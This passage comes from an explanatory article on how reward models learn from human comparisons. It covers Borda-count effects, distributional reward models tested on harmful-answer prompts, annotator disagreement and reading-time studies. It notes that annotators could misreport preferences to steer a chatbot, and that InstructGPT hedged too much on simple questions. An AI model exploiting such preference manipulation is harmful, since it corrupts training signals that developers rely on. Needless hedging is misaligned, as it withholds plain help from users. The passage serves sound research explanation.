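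| | Grant | Essay tips | Campus tours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to a low-income student | 30 | 4 | 0 |
| Value to a high-income student | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| **If 20% have low incomes:** average value | 6.0 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Share of comparisons won | 20% | 90% | 40% |
| **If 60% have low incomes:** average value | 18.0 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| Share of comparisons won | 60% | 70% | 20% |

When 20% of students have low incomes, the grant has the highest average value but the lowest learned score. Comparisons give a life-changing benefit and a slight preference equal weight, so the majority's mild dislike of reading about the grant outweighs its benefit to low-income students.

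When 60% have low incomes, the grant also wins a majority against each other topic. Essay tips still get the highest learned score, because everyone prefers them to campus tours and those wins count toward the score. Without campus tours, the grant would beat essay tips 60 to 40. The learned order of two answers can therefore depend on which third answer the developer included.

Low-income students could get the result they want by lying. If they all claimed to prefer campus tours to essay tips, the shares would become 60% for the grant, 50% for tours and 40% for tips. Borda counts are known to be vulnerable to this kind of tactic, and a paid annotator who wanted to influence a chatbot could use it too.

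Using a different formula wouldn't recover the average values. If the grant were worth 5 to low-income students instead of 30, they would make the same choices, but because they are 20% of the population, its average value would be 1.0, the lowest of the three. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order by average value from comparisons alone. They also show that the learned order matches the order by average value if the hidden differences are like random noise that affects every option in the same way.

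The theorem describes an idealised election. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Dai and Fleisig's objection that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can produce endless answers, which change during training. A reward model also has to extrapolate to answers that nobody compared. The scores therefore only tend towards the Borda count, and the exact order may differ.

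### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model should produce a range of scores for each answer. In one version, each answer has a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability of choosing $a$ over $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the means are 1 and 0. If both standard deviations are 0.5, people choose $a$ 92% of the time. If both are 2, they choose it 64% of the time. An ordinary reward model would have to represent the second case as a smaller difference in quality. Another version replaces the normal curve with separate probabilities for a fixed list of scores.

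The researchers tested the idea on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which annotators had chosen the more helpful answer for half the pairs and the less harmful one for the other half. The reward model's training data didn't include which criterion the annotators had used for each pair. The test used prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how well it predicted people's judgements of helpfulness on ordinary prompts. The last two rows use the version with a fixed list of scores.

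| Reward model | Trained on | Favours harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, ordinary use | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, cautious use | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution helped only when the researchers ranked each answer by the distribution's first percentile, the score below which the model predicts only 1% of judgements will fall. An answer that some annotators found helpful and others found harmful then gets a low score. The researchers tested only the reward models and didn't train a chatbot with them.

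This kind of caution suits dangerous requests, but it would make things worse for the low-income students. The grant has the widest spread of values, from 0 to 30, so a cautious program would avoid mentioning it. A wide distribution shows that people disagree about an answer, but someone still has to decide whether to avoid the answer, ask the user a question or give different people different answers.

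### What helps

Clearer guidelines could settle many disputes over length or unclear prompts, but there is little direct evidence of how much they help. OpenAI's annotators had detailed guidelines and a chat room for questions, and still disagreed on more than a quarter of pairs. Hosking and colleagues told workers to judge factual accuracy regardless of the prompt, but the workers still found more factual errors in a text when it appeared under the wrong prompt. They seem to have let their general impression of the text affect how they judged its details.

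The guidelines given to annotators also shape the objective. InstructGPT gave long, hedging answers to some simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told annotators to reward humility. The hedging is a fault only if that instruction was wrong, but it shows how much a model's behavior can depend on guidelines that most companies keep private.

Collecting several labels per pair reduces the effect of slips and reveals where people disagree. It helps less when annotators are inattentive. By Xing's formula, finding the better of two answers with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 21 labels if $\beta\Delta$ is 0.4. If the annotators are a quarter as attentive, the minimum rises to 325. When a confident tone misleads most annotators, more labels only increase confidence in the wrong result. Hiring fewer annotators who have the time and knowledge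 to check facts would probably be a better use of the money.

The extra labels also do little good if the reward model can't use them. Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary Bradley–Terry models on MultiPref, once with the majority verdict on each pair and once with every annotator's verdict. They then tested whether a small difference between the two answers' scores would identify the divisive pairs. Given one divisive pair and one on which annotators agreed, the first model would pick out the divisive one 46% of the time and the second 44%, both slightly worse than guessing. The AI judge they tested had the same weakness, naming a winner for 74% of the divisive pairs and 73% of the pairs on which people agreed.

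Models that learned a distribution from all the labels did better, scoring 62% on MultiPref and up to 65% on HelpSteer2. On MultiPref, the best of them also predicted preferences as accurately as the ordinary model. But 62% is modest, and a developer who discarded every pair the model flagged would lose many that people agree on. The original training method of Siththaranjan and colleagues did worse on both tests, with an accuracy of only 53% on MultiPref. Zhang and colleagues improved it by also using ties and the strength of each preference, and by accounting for how one person's opinions of two similar answers tend to be correlated.

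The most direct way to separate the causes is to ask annotators for their reasons. Someone who writes "too long" has a different preference from someone who didn't see the error in the fourth paragraph. But people may give reasons that only justify a first impression. The voters in *Worth the Wait?* tagged the same text as incorrect more often when it appeared all at once, although the speed of an answer doesn't affect whether it is true.

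Reading behaviour might provide a check on those reasons. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) records roughly how long annotators spend on each word. In one example, two answers suggest flavourings for beef patties, and one includes a strange remark that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. The annotator lingered on the remark, then chose the answer that contained it. The record rules out that the annotator missed the remark, but it doesn't show whether they found it funny, thought it harmless or pressed the wrong button.
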